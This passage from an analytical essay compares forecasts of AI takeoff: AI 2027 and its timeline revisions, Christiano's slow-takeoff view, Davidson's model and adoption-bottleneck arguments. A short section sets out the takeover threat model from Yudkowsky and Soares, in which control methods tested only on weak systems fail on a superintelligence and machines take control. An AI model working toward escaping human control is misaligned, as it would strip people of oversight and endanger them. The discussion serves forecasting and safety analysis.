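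| Step | Time people alone would need | Speed-up from AI when the step begins | Projected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 4 years | 5 times | 4 months |
| From there to a vastly better researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 4 months |
| From there to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months |

The central estimates add up to 118 years of human research in about 13 months, which is close to AI Impacts' standard for a large jump. The jump would be somewhat smaller, because normal growth in computing power would have produced some of that progress anyway.

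Kokotajlo and Lifland use Good's feedback loop and a ladder of milestones like Solomonoff's, but they fix a weakness in each. Good compared his machine with a single person, whereas their superhuman coder means that a company can run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each working 30 times as fast as its best programmer. Solomonoff assumed that discoveries never get harder, but in their forecast each step would take people about five times as long as the one before. They also treat programming and choosing experiments as separate skills, so automating one doesn't automate the other.

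The column of speed-ups is the weak part. Kokotajlo and Lifland based these figures on surveys of AI researchers and their own reasoning, and later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. If the speed-up stayed at 25 after the first step, the other two steps would take about four and a half years instead of nine months. Kokotajlo and Lifland are open about the uncertainty, giving an 80 per cent range of 2.4 to a million years of human work for the last step, and a range of June 2027 to after 2100 for superintelligence.

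When *AI 2027* was published, the year in its title was earlier than its authors' central estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 and that other members expected it even later. The forecasts have changed considerably since then.

| Date | Kokotajlo's central forecast | New input |
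|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI can replace all of a developer's programmers in late 2029 | A new model with less benefit from partial automation |
| April 2026 | The same in mid-2028 | Faster progress on long programming tasks |
| August 2026 | The same in November 2027 | Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue |
| November 2026 | AI can replace all of its researchers during 2027 | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

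Between December and August, the expected wait for automated programming shrank from about four years to fifteen months. Good's dates also moved, but he gave no measurements to explain why. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) does give measurements, including faster growth in the length of task that AI can complete. Lifland and Kokotajlo have also graded their predictions more honestly than Kurzweil graded his. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, but SWE-bench scores and the benefit of AI to research were behind it.

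By August the group put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also corrected the model to include the time needed to train a new system before anyone can use a software improvement. The correction made very fast takeoffs less likely, as one would expect from Ord's work on generation times.

The November revision deserves more caution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's report to mean that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, a speed-up of that size had less than a 4 per cent chance under even the most aggressive version of their model. They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure, which moved the median date for a superhuman researcher to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

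A surprise this large can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. If we had trusted the 4 per cent, and METR was five times more likely to report such a speed-up if it was real than if it was not, our belief in the speed-up should rise only to about 17 per cent. Lifland and colleagues had good reasons to distrust their model, since some of its inputs were guesses. But their new confidence depends heavily on one estimate that outsiders mostly can't check.

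The group has never treated an explosion as certain. In some of the simulations they described in December 2025, self-improvement stalls until developers add more computing power. At the time, Lifland gave a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within a year of automated programming and 60 per cent within three years. Acknowledging this uncertainty is a clear improvement on Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion.

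### Arguments that don't depend on a date

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction, but they don't forecast a year. Their forecast is purely conditional, so no missed date can count against it. The claim goes back to Turing's 1951 remark that machines would eventually take control.

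Today's discontinuity arguments add an account of why control would fail. Developers train modern systems without choosing their goals directly, and can test methods of control only on systems too weak to do lasting harm. Those methods then have to work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to do such harm. This problem could arise without an intelligence explosion, because a machine that took twenty years to surpass us could be just as dangerous if nobody had learned to control it. A discontinuity would make the problem worse by widening the gap between the last system people could safely test and the first dangerous one.

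The fullest argument for the speed of that leap is still the evolutionary one in Yudkowsky's earlier work, which is weak evidence about machines. The warning about control in today's arguments can be right even if Yudkowsky's earlier claim about speed is wrong, so it deserves a separate assessment. Because today's arguments give no date for the leap, years of smooth progress hardly test them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a more continuous path in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is already extremely useful. Good's forecast skipped this stage, going straight from human designers to an ultraintelligent machine. Solomonoff's earlier work is closer to Christiano's view because its equations have no jumps.

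Christiano called this a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. It is slow only compared with a sudden jump. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year. At the recent rate of roughly 3 per cent, doubling takes about 23 years.

Tom Davidson later made the idea of continuous takeoff more precise with a model in which AI automates research tasks one after another as effective computing power grows. According to the AI Futures Project, the model first predicted human-level AI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected, so the model now gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which suggests that gradual progress can still lead to human-level AI soon.

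The record so far favours Christiano's view that progress would be gradual. The clearest recent jump, the arrival of reasoning models, was equivalent to less than a year of progress at the earlier rate, and the best models have always had slightly weaker competitors. The main objection is that a slightly worse machine is sometimes useless. For example, an aeroplane that could fly only most of the way across the Atlantic was no use for crossing it.

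### Bottlenecks inside and outside the laboratory

All of these positions are mainly about what AI will be able to do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on AI's capabilities. They still expect those capabilities to keep improving fast, and they call advanced AI transformative. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier described AI as a "normal" technology in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which puts electricity and the internet in the same category.

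They use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They recommend working to speed up the trials instead of assuming that superintelligence will do away with them or that nothing can change.

This directly challenges an assumption of Good's. In the 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to the machines, after which "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He didn't say who would test the drugs or rebuild the factories. The newer position is much stronger on this point, and the lack of a visible effect on GDP fits it. Revenue fits it less well, because customers began paying for AI much sooner than most forecasters expected.

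But an AI company doesn't need a regulator's permission to improve its own training code. Slow adoption in hospitals can't prevent a feedback loop that runs entirely inside a laboratory, so this argument alone doesn't rule out a large discontinuity in capability. Kapoor and colleagues address that possibility separately. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can verify success and open-ended ones, and they think research is mostly open-ended. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

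Dreyfus similarly warned that quick success on simple problems didn't mean success on harder ones would follow. The modern version of this argument is better because the researchers making it plan to repeat the test with each generation of models and say they want early warning if they are wrong. A few rejected papers are weak evidence about what next year's agents will do.

### Where they disagree and what would change their minds

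The two sides are closer on this question than they seem. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote in 2025 that judging research is harder than judging code, and gave a 30 per cent chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one. In that case, they thought people working without AI would probably need 2 to 15 years to solve it. Kapoor and colleagues would presumably put the chance much higher. Both sides can therefore learn from the same experiments.

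Christiano's forecast conflicts with the AI Futures Project's, and the date superintelligence arrives could settle the disagreement. If it arrives in 2028, world output will not have had time to double over four years first. But his test is flawed because output depends on adoption as well as capability. Capability could rise as smoothly as he expected without showing up in the growth figures if institutions were slow to adopt it.

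| Possible observation | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Experts who don't know the author regularly accept research papers by AI agents | Weaken the case that open-ended work is a lasting barrier |
| Agents keep failing such tests while their scores on checkable tasks keep rising | Weaken the forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 |
| World output doubles in four years, before it doubles in one | Confirm Christiano's version of a takeoff |
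| Superintelligence arrives while the world economy is still growing at about 3 per cent | Refute Christiano's version and support a sudden leap |
| Very capable AI is available for years, but drug approvals and productivity barely change | Support the view that organisations set the pace |

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the hardest to test in advance. Reliable control of systems that could do serious harm would be the best evidence against it, but they argue that success with weaker systems shows little. The speed of progress would be only indirect evidence for or against their argument.

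If no superhuman AI researcher has arrived by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's date forecast will have failed, but its conditional forecast will be no more refuted than Good's was in 1978. The conditional forecast would be damaged much more if AI took over all the research at a leading company and progress a year later was only two or three times as fast as it was before AI. The condition would then have been met without an explosion. That outcome is the third row of the table of histories, and nobody has yet been in a position to observe it.
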